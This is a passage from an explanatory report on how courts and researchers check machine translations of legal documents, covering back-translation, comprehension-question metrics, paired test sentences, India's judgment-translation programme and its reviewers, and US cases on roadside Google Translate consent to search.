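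The same can happen whenever a legal term is translated in its everyday sense, because the wrong translation is still something the source word can mean. The error becomes visible only if the software uses a different English word for that meaning. "Holiday granted" would alarm any judge, so her check depends on whether the software returns "holiday" or its synonym "leave". Back-translation works better when the source language has another, more usual word for the everyday meaning. "The Mattress" in the English version of the Moroccan family code might come back as "martaba", a modern Arabic word for a mattress, instead of the code's own term, and an Arabic lawyer would notice.

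The table applies the method to examples of all four kinds of term error and to one correct translation. The back-translations are the most obvious ones, and a real system might produce others.

| Source | Translation | Likely back-translation | What a reader of the source language notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| "without consideration" | "sin consideración" (everyday sense) | "without consideration" | nothing |
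| "without consideration" | "sin contraprestación" (correct) | "without compensation" | a possible error |
| "larceny" through a smashed car window | "hurto" (wrong legal term) | "theft" | nothing |
| "limited partnership" | the Polish for a limited company (wrong legal term) | "limited liability company" | a clear error |
| "acción ejecutiva" | "executive action" (invented literal rendering) | "acción ejecutiva" | nothing |
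| "STS" | "STS" (untranslated) | "STS" | nothing in the round trip, but the letters stand out in the translation |

For "consideration", the wrong translation comes back perfectly and the right one comes back changed. A clean round trip can therefore make an error more likely, not less. Let *e* be the share of a term's translations that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong translations that come back clean, and *c* the share of correct translations that come back clean. Then

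$$P(\text{error}\mid\text{clean return}) = \frac{e\,h}{e\,h + (1-e)\,c}$$

In an invented example, 5% of translations contain an error (*e*), and back-translation comes back clean for 80% of the wrong translations (*h*) and 60% of the correct ones (*c*). The probability of an error after a clean return is then 6.6%, slightly higher than the 5% before the check. A clean return lowers the probability of an error only if *h* is smaller than *c*. That is normally true of omissions and wrong numbers but may not be true of semi-technical terms.

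Back-translation can reveal fewer errors after the model is trained on similar documents. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, tested this on farm machinery manuals, which reuse standard sentences much as judgments do. The test sets contained planted errors in 24 languages, such as a wrong number, a missing "not", or a "must" weakened to "should". A small language model translated the altered passages back into English, both before and after training on other manuals from the same manufacturer. The training raised its translation-quality scores, but many errors that had been visible in the earlier back-translations no longer appeared, above all the weakened obligations. In the two test manuals, 69% and 42% of the passages also appeared word for word in the training manuals, so the model had often already seen the correct English sentence.

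A court could have the same problem. A back-translator trained on Supreme Court judgments would learn that many of them open with "Leave granted", and it might write those words whatever the Hindi meant. Oksanen also trained a copy of the model to compare the English and the translation directly. This checker detected most of the planted errors, but most of the alerts Oksanen checked on real Finnish translations were false.

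A court that still wants to use back-translation would do better with several independent general systems, because one may write "holiday" where another writes "leave". Bible translation has a similar practice. *User Study for Improving Tools for Bible Translation* (2023) reports that consultants usually rely on back-translations to assess accuracy, and that having more than one version helped people grasp the text.

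### What people catch with it

Studies of people using back-translation have had mixed results. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021), people writing in a language they didn't know were more confident when they saw a back-translation, but the translations they produced were no better.

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) gave 65 physicians 28 sentences from emergency-department discharge instructions, along with Google Translate's Chinese versions. None of the physicians knew Chinese. They decided whether to give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with either a back-translation or a quality-estimation label. The main measure rewarded confident correct decisions and penalised confident wrong ones. It rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with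 quality estimation, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation, which was not a significant change.

Back-translation was much better than a quality label at helping physicians catch dangerous errors. One sentence told a patient how often to take two antibiotics, and its Chinese translation was inadequate and highly risky. Of the physicians who saw a back-translation, 94% refused to give it to the patient, compared with 53% of those who saw a quality label. The researchers chose some sentences because they contained words with several meanings, so ambiguity doesn't always make back-translation fail. But the results aren't broken down by type of error, and a wrong dose usually shows up in the back-translation, while a mistranslation of "leave" may not.

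Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour. Half of the 20 translations were safe. Participants decided correctly 71.6% of the time when they saw a back-translation, 69.3% when they read a language model's explanation and 64.7% when they saw highlighted errors. They were generally better at recognising good translations than bad ones. The bad translations came from a set in which GPT-4o had planted errors by omitting, adding or altering words, and such changes tend to show up in the back-translation.

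Ki and colleagues also point out that back-translation is unsuitable for people who read only the target language. The judge could use it to check a Hindi judgment before releasing it, but a litigant who reads only Hindi couldn't.

Back-translation can also help reviewers choose what to read. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this on 3,000 English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. A program translated the English back into Pali and compared the result with the original. Reading the worst-scoring fifth would have caught 139 (67.1%) of the major errors, but 461 of the 600 translations in that fifth had no major error. A score that combined the novelty of the source passage with a comparison to other translations caught 147, including 128 of the same errors, so back-translation added little.

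### Round trips as a test of systems

Researchers also use round trips to rank translation systems, because a judge then needs to compare only two English texts. For *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had more than 50 models translate 100 English sentences into 29 languages and back. Thirteen sentences test ambiguous words, as in "The composer scored the film in under three weeks". Three small language models rated how much of the meaning survived, and on a sample of 300 round trips their average ratings correlated at 0.78 with professional annotators' ratings.

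But the annotators were also comparing English with English, so their agreement can't show whether the intermediate translation was right. A model that used the verb for scoring a goal and then translated it back as "scored" would get full marks. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the two directions can cancel out.

In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) translate each English text through four languages in turn, such as Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Punjabi, and then back into English. A language model scores the result using MQM penalties, with a pass mark of 80. On 12 sentences with ambiguous words, the pass rate averaged 39.2% across 22 model configurations. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 68.8%. Even recent models therefore lose the sense of ambiguous words over a long chain, though the score doesn't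 show which of the five translations went wrong.

Skorobogat and colleagues argue that the method is robust because the models rank in nearly the same order on these difficult sentences as on the rest of the benchmark. But both rankings come from round-trip translation, so neither would reflect an error that round-trip translation hides.

### Asking questions about the translation

Evaluators can also test what a reader learns from a translation. They write questions about the source text, and people or programs answer them once from the source and once from the translation. Different answers suggest an error.

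*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) automates comprehension questions for people who can't read the target language. GPT-4o lists the facts in a source sentence, and a second program discards any that the sentence doesn't support. Llama 3 70B, an open language model, writes questions from the remaining facts. It answers each question twice, once from the source and once from a back-translation of the machine translation. The score is the average similarity of the paired answers, measured, for instance, by the words they share.

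The system did well on planted errors. Altering the meaning of a word lowered the score to 0.496 on average, compared with 0.815 for a spelling mistake. The differences were much smaller for real errors in medical translations. Segments whose worst error was neutral averaged 0.736, and those with a critical error averaged 0.688.

In a simulation of accepting or rejecting medical translations, AskQE's decisions matched the human annotations 75.75% of the time, compared with 63.77% for xCOMET and 68.85% for a metric that compares the source with the back-translation. But a much simpler rule, which rejected a translation only after about five mismatched answers, reached 74.19%. Segments had an average of 3.4 questions, so this rule can have rejected very few translations, and accepting nearly everything would apparently have done almost as well as AskQE. Rejecting translations after about one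 mismatch matched the human annotations only 42.16% of the time, which suggests that many mismatches are harmless differences in wording.

The averaging also makes an error in one legal term harder to detect. A segment with three matching answers and one completely wrong answer would score 0.75, above the average for segments with only neutral errors.

### What may the petitioner do next?

The table uses an Indian Supreme Court order that says only "Leave granted", translated into Hindi as "chutti swikriti". It compares answers based on the English, on the Hindi as a Hindi speaker would read it, and on a back-translation that happens to restore the original words.

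| Question | English order | Hindi, read directly | Hindi, translated back as "leave granted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the court grant? | leave | time off | leave |
| What may the petitioner do next? | argue her appeal | take time off, or unclear | argue her appeal |
| Must the court now give a reasoned judgment? | yes | unclear | yes |

A program that works from the back-translation, as AskQE does, would find no difference. Even an excellent back-translation system can translate "chutti" as "leave" and so mask the error, although Ki, Duh and Carpuat expected a good system to be unlikely to mask errors.

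Reading the Hindi directly helps, but the choice of question also matters. Asking "What did the court grant?" produces the answers "leave" and "time off", which many similarity measures would count as a match because they are near-synonyms in everyday English. Answering "What may the petitioner do next?" requires choosing one sense of "leave", so the answers can't be confused.

A program like AskQE would probably not ask that question, since it looks for facts in the sentence and the two words don't mention an appeal. A lawyer has to write the question and the expected answer. Whoever answers must also not know too much, because a language model that has processed thousands of Indian judgments, or a Hindi-speaking lawyer, might recognise the formula behind the odd Hindi and answer correctly anyway. Lay readers are a better test, but they may not know what follows from permission to appeal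 even when the translation is right. Giving a second group a correct human translation would show how much of the confusion the machine translation causes.

The comprehension question also has to suit the document. In a final judgment, "leave granted" is followed by the appeal, so readers could work out the court's decision from the rest of the text and answer correctly despite the mistranslation.

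TREQA, the metric from *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), has a language model write questions about a paragraph and answer them directly from each translation, without back-translation. The model can also see the competing translations before it writes the questions, so it can ask about the points where they differ. In a judgment, this would help if one system wrote "anumati" and another "chutti", but if both wrote "chutti", nothing would prompt the model to ask about the term.

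The test measured how often TREQA preferred the same one of two literary translations as human experts did. Guessing would score 50%. On 180 comparisons, TREQA's best result with a reference translation was 65.0%, compared with 62.2% for COMET. With so few comparisons, the 95% interval around 65% runs from about 58% to 72%, so the two may be equally good. Without a reference, TREQA's best result was 57.8%. On a second set, which paired human translations with Google's, TREQA scored between 40% and 59%, and a language-model judge did better in all three languages.

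Fernandes and colleagues found that some questions missed the error and others repeated it. When the model wrote the questions and answer key together, it often copied answers from whichever translation came first, even when it was worse. Having the model answer again from the source or the reference reduced this bias. For legal terms, a fixed set of questions with a lawyer's answers would avoid this bias.

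Comprehension questions can expose all four kinds of term error if someone asks the right one. Readers who see "executive action" instead of "enforcement proceedings" will give the wrong answer to "Who is trying to recover what?" Someone who sees "hurto" used for a theft through a smashed window may underestimate the likely sentence. An untranslated "STS" leaves a lay reader unable to say which court decided, though a language model probably knows the abbreviation. The method tests a single translation, and averaging the results over many translations gives a score for the system. In the study of COVID-19 guidance, people who saw a table of questions and answers made the right decision 76.5% of the time, the highest rate. The lead over back-translation wasn't significant, though, and the answers in the table also came from a back-translation.

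### The same word in two contexts

Paired test sentences find out in advance whether a system can tell two senses of a word apart. In the contrastive version, the evaluators supply both a correct translation and a wrong one that differs only in the ambiguous word. The system doesn't translate anything. It calculates how probable each version is, and it passes if

$$P(\text{correct translation}\mid\text{source}) > P(\text{wrong translation}\mid\text{source})$$

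ContraWSD, a 2017 test set, applies this to German nouns such as "Schlange", which can mean a snake or a line of people. *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms* (2018) explains that where "line" is correct, the wrong versions contain "snake" or "serpent". The German–English part has about 7,200 test cases covering 84 word senses, with an average of 3.5 wrong versions each. *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) gives an average of 2.4 senses per noun, so these cases cover only about 35 nouns. A legal test could start with a similarly short list of terms.

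Neural systems resolved about 70% of the ambiguities in ContraWSD, but such a result doesn't necessarily predict what a system will write. A system may prefer "line" to "snake" and still produce a third, wrong word when it translates freely. Users of commercial translation software also often can't see the probabilities this test compares. Tests of free translation are more useful to a court. *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes a follow-up at the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation in which systems translated 3,249 German sentences in the ordinary way. DiBiMT, the benchmark with lists of good and bad translations, also works on free output.

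Other test sets check whether a system uses earlier sentences. *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation* (2023) describes a collection of two-sentence examples, 200 of them on word choice, in which the right translation depends on the first sentence. "Leave granted" needs this kind of test because the clue to its meaning is elsewhere in the document.

### Building a legal set

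Lawyers and translators could build a legal test set by choosing terms that systems tend to mistranslate and finding sentences that use each one in its legal and its everyday sense. A lawyer who knows the target legal system would list acceptable and wrong translations. The legal and everyday sentences should be similar, so that a system can't pick the right sense just from the style of the text.

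| Source sentence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Leave granted. The registry will list the appeal for hearing." | "anumati" (permission) | "chutti" (time off) |
| "The company granted her two weeks' leave." | "chutti" | "anumati" |
| "In consideration of a payment of €5,000, the seller will transfer her shares." | "como contraprestación por", "a cambio de" | "en consideración a" (out of regard for) |
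| "In consideration of his age, the court reduced the sentence." | "en consideración a" | "como contraprestación por" |
| "El abordaje entre los dos buques ocurrió en aguas españolas." | "collision" | "boarding" |
| "El abordaje del buque por los inspectores ocurrió en aguas españolas." | "boarding" | "collision" |

Systems should get credit for a pair only if both sentences are right. Without this rule, a system that always translated "leave" as "anumati" would score 50%, as would one that always used "chutti"; with it, both score zero. The rule also penalizes a system that overapplies a glossary and writes "contraprestación" wherever it meets "consideration".

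A test should present each legal sentence with different amounts of context, such as the sentence alone, the whole paragraph and the whole judgment. If a system translates "Leave granted." correctly only when it has the whole judgment, the court mustn't send it sentences separately. The test sentences should also be new and unpublished. Burkert and colleagues keep theirs private because models may train on public ones. By now, a model could have learned that "Leave granted." doesn't refer to an approved holiday without learning to translate other legal terms.

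With 40 terms and five pairs for each, the set would have 200 pairs. If a system passed all of them, its true failure rate on similar pairs could still be as high as about 1.5%, using the usual 95% upper bound of three divided by the number of trials. The actual uncertainty is greater, because five pairs that test "consideration" are not five independent trials.

Paired sentences mainly detect translations that give a legal term its everyday meaning. They can also detect a wrong legal term if the pairs differ in their facts, such as one larceny with a smashed window and one without, and a lawyer can add invented literal renderings and untranslated terms to the list of wrong answers. Terms outside the set go untested. A good score describes the system but doesn't guarantee that it will translate a particular judgment correctly, since the next document may use a familiar term in an unfamiliar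 context. The score also applies only to the set-up tested, so a court would have to run the sentences through its own software, including any step that splits documents into sentences, and repeat the test after each update.

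## How do courts that use machine translation check it?

Courts mostly check machine translation by having a person read the output, though a set of paired sentences would let them test the software before relying on it. India uses human readers on a very large scale. Its official papers show who these readers are and how much they earn, which gives a basis for judging how likely they are to catch a legal term translated with its everyday meaning.

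### India's drive to translate its judgments

The Supreme Court of India writes its judgments in English, which many of the people affected by them can't read. In November 2019 it launched SUVAS (Supreme Court Vidhik Anuvaad Software), which translates judgments and orders into Indian languages. An early article in ThePrint, *Supreme Court will now translate daily orders and judgments into 9 languages*, says the software was meant to let litigants follow their own cases without depending on a lawyer. It was also meant to translate police and trial documents into English, because criminal appeals brought through legal aid were waiting for those translations. National Law University Jodhpur describes SUVAS as working in both directions between English and 19 Indian languages.

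Court officials told ThePrint that they were testing the tools for more than 90% accuracy and that people would handle the remaining 10%. They didn't explain what the 90% measured. If it meant words, a 5,000-word judgment could contain 500 errors, and if it meant sentences, one in ten could need correction. Either way, the plan works only if reviewers can find the errors, and a legal term translated in its everyday sense doesn't look wrong.

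Translation was slow at first. Supreme Court Observer's *SC Releases 1,268 Translated Judgments on Republic Day 2023* (2023) reported 2,283 translations on the court's judgments portal, compared with 34,015 judgments in English. All but 177 of the translations were in Hindi.

*Seeking willingness from Judicial Officers and Advocates* (Dudeja, 2023), an email sent from the Delhi High Court to the city's district judges on 13 September 2023, passed on the Chief Justice's wish to have about 36,000 judgments in Hindi before 26 November. It gave the district judges three days to send in the names of willing reviewers. Meeting the deadline would have meant translating nearly 490 judgments a day. In December 2024, a year after the deadline, the Hindi total was 36,324, according to *Use of AI for Translation of Judicial Proceedings* (Ministry of Law and Justice, 2024), a reply to a question in parliament.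 There were another 42,765 translations in 17 other languages.

The High Courts, which sit below the Supreme Court, have followed. The Ministry of Law and Justice's *AI in the Judicial System* (2025) lists 14 that were using AI to translate judgments by March 2025, into languages including Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Urdu. The Allahabad High Court had translated more than 82,000 of its own judgments at the time of an earlier LiveLaw report, and it passed 100,000 in October 2026. Its total should keep growing quickly, because the court widened its policy on 17 March 2026. According to LawChakra's *Major Legal Reform*, it now translates every final judgment or order of three pages or more, in addition to those it approves for the law reports. This adds many routine cases, which the parties themselves are more likely to read than lawyers are.

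### Who reads the Hindi, and for how much

The Delhi email asked for a panel of retired judges, serving district judges, trainee judges, retired translators and advocates, preferably with at least three years in practice. In principle this is a good choice, because a Hindi-speaking district judge knows both languages and the law. A notice from the Allahabad High Court (2023) also sought recruits from the court's own staff. It asked volunteers to translate a sample judgment, which an officer of the translation section would assess. That test shows whether someone can translate, but a reviewer also needs to spot errors in a translation that reads well.

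The Supreme Court pays reviewers ₹100 (a little over one US dollar) per page of the English original. In an experiment on legal texts described below, professional translators took an average of 57 minutes to correct a machine translation of about 250 words. At that speed, a reviewer would spend an hour and a half on a 400-word page and earn about ₹66 an hour. Reviewers in India probably work much faster, since the translators in the experiment were preparing examination passages and could look up whatever they liked. But paying by the page encourages reviewers to read fast, which is easy to do when the Hindi is fluent.

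The translators also have a heavy workload. According to Andhra Pradesh High Court's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), 23 translators had been assigned 2,997 Supreme Court judgments, about 130 each, and the court had uploaded 1,875 of them. It had paid the translators ₹589,100, or about ₹314 for each uploaded judgment, though some payments may still have been due.

None of the government's accounts gives a figure for the quality of the translations. In its 2025 reply, the Ministry of Law and Justice passed on the Supreme Court's list of difficulties with AI, which included translation accuracy and the need to verify machine-translated documents by hand. Asked about impact assessments of AI in the courts and their findings on jobs, the ministry answered that nobody had conducted one. The Press Information Bureau's *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (February 2026) states that committees of the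 Supreme Court and the High Courts oversee "quality and constitutional accuracy", but it gives no error rate and doesn't describe how the committees would find errors.

The missing figure, the share of errors that reviewers catch, matters because courts translate so many judgments. Suppose the software gives a legal term its everyday sense in 2% of 100,000 translated judgments. If reviewers catch half of these errors, 1,000 published judgments still contain one, compared with 100 if they catch 95%. A court could measure this share with little effort by slipping a few known errors into the texts it sends reviewers and counting how many they correct.

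### The draft rules of 2026

The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), which the court opened for comment on 3 June, would let courts translate judgments and case documents with AI but formally require a person to check the result for "accuracy and fidelity to the original". Fidelity is the right thing to check, but the translation clause does not say whether the reviewer must know law or read both languages. The neighbouring clause on transcribing hearings is stricter because it requires a designated officer to certify that the transcript is accurate.

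Another regulation weakens the requirement. Under it, officers must take reasonable care to verify AI output, but the responsible officer can skip verification after recording the reasons. It also exempts classes of tool from case-by-case checks if they serve only administrative functions and the court's AI secretariat has certified them as reliable. The draft counts every function except adjudication as administrative, and adjudication covers applying the law to facts and pronouncing judgment. Translating a judgment after it has been delivered could therefore count as administrative. The requirement for translations should survive, because a specific clause normally prevails over a general one, but a busy registry could argue that it can skip the check.

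Other parts of the draft could produce the missing figures. The draft provides for testing a system in isolation, including for accuracy, before a court adopts it, and for audits at least once a year. Each court would keep a register of its AI systems and the incidents recorded for each one. An "AI incident" includes an erroneous output that creates a substantial risk of harm, and harm includes damage to a person's rights. A published translation that misstates what a court decided would seem to qualify. However, the register would under-report everyday-sense errors because they are hard to notice, which is also why they are dangerous.

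The comment period closed on 20 June 2026. In late November, the Hindi newspaper Jagran was still describing the rules as a draft.

### Courts that leave translation to professionals

The Rules of Procedure of the Court of Justice of the European Union call for a language service staffed by experts with legal training and a thorough knowledge of several EU languages. These lawyer-linguists are responsible for the translation whatever software they use, and only the text in the language of the case is authentic. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court avoids most of the problem because it generally publishes a judgment only in the language of the proceedings. For its leading decisions, it adds a headnote in German, French and Italian that is short enough for a lawyer to check closely.

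Canada's federal courts must provide their judgments in both English and French. To help them do this, researchers trained TransLI, a statistical translation system, on the courts' decisions. In a 2009 pilot study, translators corrected its English version of a French judgment, and the researchers concluded that the software could produce "a cost-effective revisable text". The study is weak evidence for that conclusion because it tested only one judgment, which closely resembled the training data. Canadian legal professionals, including some who aren't translators, also use machine translation and AI tools for legal texts themselves. When a non-translator does this, the only reviewer may be the person who wanted the translation, who often can't judge it.

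*Post-editing vs. translating in the legal context*, by Killman and Rodríguez-Castro, reviews several studies of European Commission translators, who work on legislation and may choose whether to use the Commission's in-house machine translation system. On average, French, Finnish and Polish translators worked faster when they corrected machine output than when they translated from scratch, although the Polish translators varied a good deal. The French and Finnish translators rated the output between 3 and 4 out of 5.

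A study of Dutch translators at the Commission found that they mainly changed register, style and syntax, although the same system's German and Slovene output contained the wrong terms mentioned earlier. Because the languages differ, this doesn't prove that the Dutch translators overlooked wrong terms. But it raises the question of whether reviewers focus on what sounds wrong, since they can spot awkward syntax, but not a wrong sense, by reading the translation alone.

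### Does the reviewer catch the error?

Killman and Rodríguez-Castro tested how post-editing, which means correcting a machine translation rather than translating from scratch, affects legal translation. They recruited 26 professional English-Spanish translators, most of whom worked part-time. Each translated one passage of about 250 words into Spanish and post-edited Google Translate's version of another. The passages were an order releasing someone from custody and a workplace policy on drugs and alcohol, both from the American Translators Association's certification examinations. A certified grader marked most of the translations without knowing which had been post-edited. Funding ran out for the last four participants, so someone who did know graded theirs, following the first grader's pattern.

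| Average | Post-edited | Translated from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per passage | 14.5 | 22.9 |
| Penalty points (lower is better) | 21.9 | 34.7 |
| Time in minutes | 56.6 | 67.1 |

The post-edited passages had 37% fewer errors, a statistically significant difference. The evidence that post-editing saved time was weaker (p = 0.07). Neither years of experience nor professional credentials significantly affected quality.

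This is good evidence for machine translation with human review, and part of the gain came from legal terms. Google's system translated "contempt" as "desacato", the offence against a court, rather than the everyday "desprecio" (scorn). It translated "appear", in the sense of coming before a court, as "comparecer" rather than the everyday "aparecer". Seventeen of the 26 participants said the output had helped with terms.

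The errors that got through are more worrying. Killman and Rodríguez-Castro list five poor translations in the machine's output:

| English | Machine's Spanish | Better Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| upon conviction | convicta | una vez condenado |
| shall be terminated (an employee) | se dará por terminado | será despedido |
| found in violation of | que se encuentre en violación de | que infrinja |
| will not be eligible for rehire | no será elegible para la recontratación | no podrá ser contratado de nuevo |
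| users (of drugs) | usuarios | consumidores |

"Convicta", a feminine adjective that doesn't fit the sentence, was the only one of the five errors that every post-editor corrected. Each of the other four survived in at least one finished translation. "Se dará por terminado" comes close to an everyday-sense error, because it translates "terminated" as "considered finished" where the policy means that the company will dismiss the employee. "Usuarios" is the usual word for users of a service or a computer. So post-editors sometimes accepted errors that looked right, though they all caught the one that looked wrong. This pattern is based on five examples, and Killman and Rodríguez-Castro don't report how many people accepted each error.

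Half of the participants reported that the machine output had saved them time thinking about how to translate a term or phrase. That explains why they worked faster, but it may also explain why they were less vigilant, because a reviewer who is offered a plausible term has less reason to ask whether it is the right one. Two participants finished in under half an hour with scores good enough to pass the examination. Machine errors that they had left uncorrected accounted for more than half of one participant's penalty points and all of the other's. The first had also made 23 unnecessary changes, and the second had made nine.

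Google's system was still statistical at the time of the experiment, and its grammar was bad enough that 24 of the 26 participants noticed errors in it. Current systems write much more smoothly and probably make fewer mistakes with terms, but the remaining mistakes are harder to notice. It is not known whether reviewers now catch a larger or smaller share of them, though an experiment with errors planted in current output could test this.

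Earlier experiments with Google's statistical system had less consistent results. Two studies of English and Chinese found that post-editing improved legal translations, slightly in two tests and substantially in a third. In a study of English and Turkish, people produced slightly better legal translations without the machine's version, using only the internet for help.

In *Quality and usability of free online machine translation tools* (Ziobro, 2026), six sworn translators marked and corrected Polish versions of an English legal text produced by the free versions of DeepL and ChatGPT. They found the output largely inadequate for legal use, and their greatest difficulties included terminology and phrases copied too literally from English. The study shows that experienced legal translators find many wrong terms when asked to look for errors, but it doesn't show how many they missed, because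 nobody had an independent list of the errors in the text.

The Swiss lawyers who rated translations for SwiLTra-Bench sometimes disagreed sharply about the same text, even though they had explicit rules for wrong terms. According to official accounts, India's reviewers work under far less favourable conditions.

### Readers who have only the translation

Courts limit the harm from undetected errors by giving the translation no legal force. Bar and Bench reports that the Delhi High Court's first Hindi judgments came with a notice that the translation was only to help litigants understand the case in their own language. The English version was authentic and governed the judgment's execution. The Free Press Journal's *Kerala HC becomes first Indian High Court to deliver judgements* describes a similar notice on that court's first two Malayalam translations, which made the English version final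 and binding in a dispute. These notices depart from the original plan. An official had told ThePrint that the Supreme Court didn't want to publish translations with a disclaimer, because it wanted them to be authentic before anyone saw them.

Such a notice is useful because, if both versions had legal force, a losing party could search the translation for a mistake to exploit, and one wrong word could change who owes what. The notice also lets a court publish translations of thousands of judgments that it could not afford to have professionals translate.

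But it helps only those who can consult the English. A litigant who reads no English learns from it that something in the text may be wrong but can't find out what. If the Hindi misleads her into missing a deadline or giving up an appeal, she is harmed by an error that she was the person least able to detect.

Machine translation should also be compared with what people would realistically have had without it. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, a case study of machine translation at an American emergency call centre, point out that press coverage often compares machine translation with no translation at all. In their case, the proper comparison is with the human interpreters that the law requires. In India, the right comparison depends on the litigant. Many would otherwise have relied on a lawyer's summary or received nothing in their own language, and for them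 an imperfect translation is probably still a gain. Where the court used to commission a human translation, machine translation may be worse.

The call centre, a public body, does much less checking than the Indian courts. Its software translates text messages to and from emergency staff and is advertised as supporting 55 languages. Court, Downing and Elsner found in September 2025 that the supplier had given the staff no evaluation data and that no translator checked any output, even afterwards. The sender is not told that a machine is translating and never sees the translation.

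A court could make its notices more useful by printing the English term in brackets after the Hindi wherever a judgment uses a word from a short list of risky ones. A relative or a local lawyer could then check that term without reading the whole English judgment. This would take little work, because a program can find the listed words in the source.

When an Indian case begins in a court that works in a regional language, the Supreme Court often reads the trial judgment in English translation. Daksha Legal's *In matters of law, words are of indispensable importance* (2025) reproduces a passage from *Zoharbee v. Imam Khan*, decided on 16 October 2025, in which two Supreme Court judges said they were dissatisfied with the English translation of a civil court's judgment. They wrote that "each word, every comma" affects how a reader understands the matter, and noted that other judges of the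 court had raised a similar concern that March. The passage doesn't identify the words at fault or how the translation was made, so it isn't evidence against machine translation, but it does show that poor translations reach the country's highest court. The usual notice doesn't help there, because even if the regional-language original is authoritative, the judges deciding the appeal are reading the English.

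### A translated request to search a car

Nobody reviews a police officer's roadside translation until the case comes to court. The best-known American decision about such a translation is *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), from the US District Court for the District of Kansas.

On 21 September 2017, a Kansas state trooper, Ryan Wolting, stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora for driving a car with a suspended registration. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English and Wolting spoke no Spanish, so Wolting typed his questions into Google Translate and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish. Wolting asked to search the car, pointing to his eyes and then to the vehicle. Cruz-Zamora said yes, and Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. A search without a warrant is lawful if the person consents, but the government must prove that the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely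 and intelligently given". Cruz-Zamora testified that he hadn't understood the question.

Trooper Wolting remembered typing either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car". Nobody had recorded what he typed or what appeared on the screen, so the words at issue were a reconstruction from his memory and a later test of the software. An interpreter testified that Google Translate turned "Can I search the car" into "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", and translated that back as "Can I find the car". "Buscar" means to look for something, while the usual verb for a police search of a car is "registrar".

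This resembles an everyday-sense error, although English speakers with no legal knowledge also understand "search the car" as looking through it. English uses "search" both for looking through a thing and for looking for one, while Spanish has separate verbs. The software picked the wrong verb and produced a grammatical question. The interpreters told the court that Google Translate gave only literal translations and couldn't take context into account. That was an overstatement by 2017, when Google was using a neural system that could draw on the whole sentence. The trooper's question contained a clue to the right meaning, since a trooper sitting next to a car has no reason to ask whether he may look for it.

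Back-translation exposed the problem here because the software returned "find". If it had returned "search for", an English speaker might not have thought twice.

The government argued that Wolting had reasonably relied on a Google product and should benefit from the good-faith exception, which lets prosecutors use evidence when an officer acted on someone else's mistake. It also argued that an officer with no Spanish couldn't have judged a human interpreter's accuracy either. This is a fair point about the officer, but an interpreter can ask for clarification, notice the driver's confusion and later testify about the exchange. Judge Carlos Murguia accepted that the software might be reasonable for asking a driver's name or destination, but not for obtaining consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially since Wolting had admitted that a live interpreter would be more reliable. He excluded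 the drugs from evidence.

The wording was only one factor in the case. By one interpreter's count, Cruz-Zamora said nine times during the stop that he didn't understand. Just before the apparent consent, he said something about going to look for an object in front of the car, and when Wolting asked whether he understood, he said no. Wolting typed again, and Cruz-Zamora answered, "Ah, okay. Yeah…yeah. Go. Yes." He may have read "buscar" in its ordinary sense of "to look for", but there is no record of the screen to confirm this.

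Other courts have weighed similar words differently. The Kansas opinion discusses *Salas Antuna* (2017), and the legal news site Above the Law quotes at length from *Ramirez-Mendoza*, which arose from a 2020 stop in Pennsylvania.

| Case | Spanish request | Other evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Salas Antuna* | "Puedo buscar", spoken by an officer who had looked it up in Google Translate | the officer first asked in English, and the driver opened the boot | evidence allowed |
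| *Cruz-Zamora* | "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", as reconstructed | repeated confusion and no record of the screen | evidence excluded |
| *Ramirez-Mendoza* | a statement with "registrar", captured on video | the driver said "uh-huh" and nodded | no valid consent, but search upheld on other grounds |

One court accepted "buscar", the wrong verb. In *Ramirez-Mendoza*, another court refused to accept "registrar", the right one, because the government had offered no evidence that it means "to search", although a Spanish dictionary would have supplied it. The court's second and better objection was that the app had turned a question into a statement. According to an FBI linguist, it told the driver "I like to search the car to make sure that it is all right", and a person is less free to refuse an announcement than a request. The judges were deciding whether a particular person had agreed to a search,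 so they looked at the whole encounter, and their decisions can't serve as a record of which translations were correct.

American rules on who must check a machine translation are patchy. In federal trials, Rule 604 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an interpreter to be qualified and to swear or affirm that she will translate truthfully, which implies that the interpreter is a person. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted an explicit rule for health programmes that receive federal money. A qualified human translator must review machine translations of texts that are critical to a patient's rights, or that contain complex, non-literal or technical language. Most legal documents would meet that description, but the rule doesn't cover courts or the police.

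The *Ramirez-Mendoza* court described a simpler safeguard, a consent form accurately translated in advance that the driver reads and signs. Translating in advance would also suit much of what courts write. "Leave granted" and similar formulas recur in thousands of judgments, so a panel of bilingual lawyers could agree on one translation of each and have the software insert it, after checking that the formula is used in its legal sense. The reviewers, paid ₹100 a page, could then spend their time on new sentences.

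## How could fidelity to legal meaning be measured?

A court that wanted an error rate for its translations would need a measure that responds to a single wrong term. Researchers in Hong Kong have proposed a score designed for translated judgments that gives legal accuracy more than half the weight, but it is an average, so one wrong term may barely change it.

### A score for Hong Kong judgments

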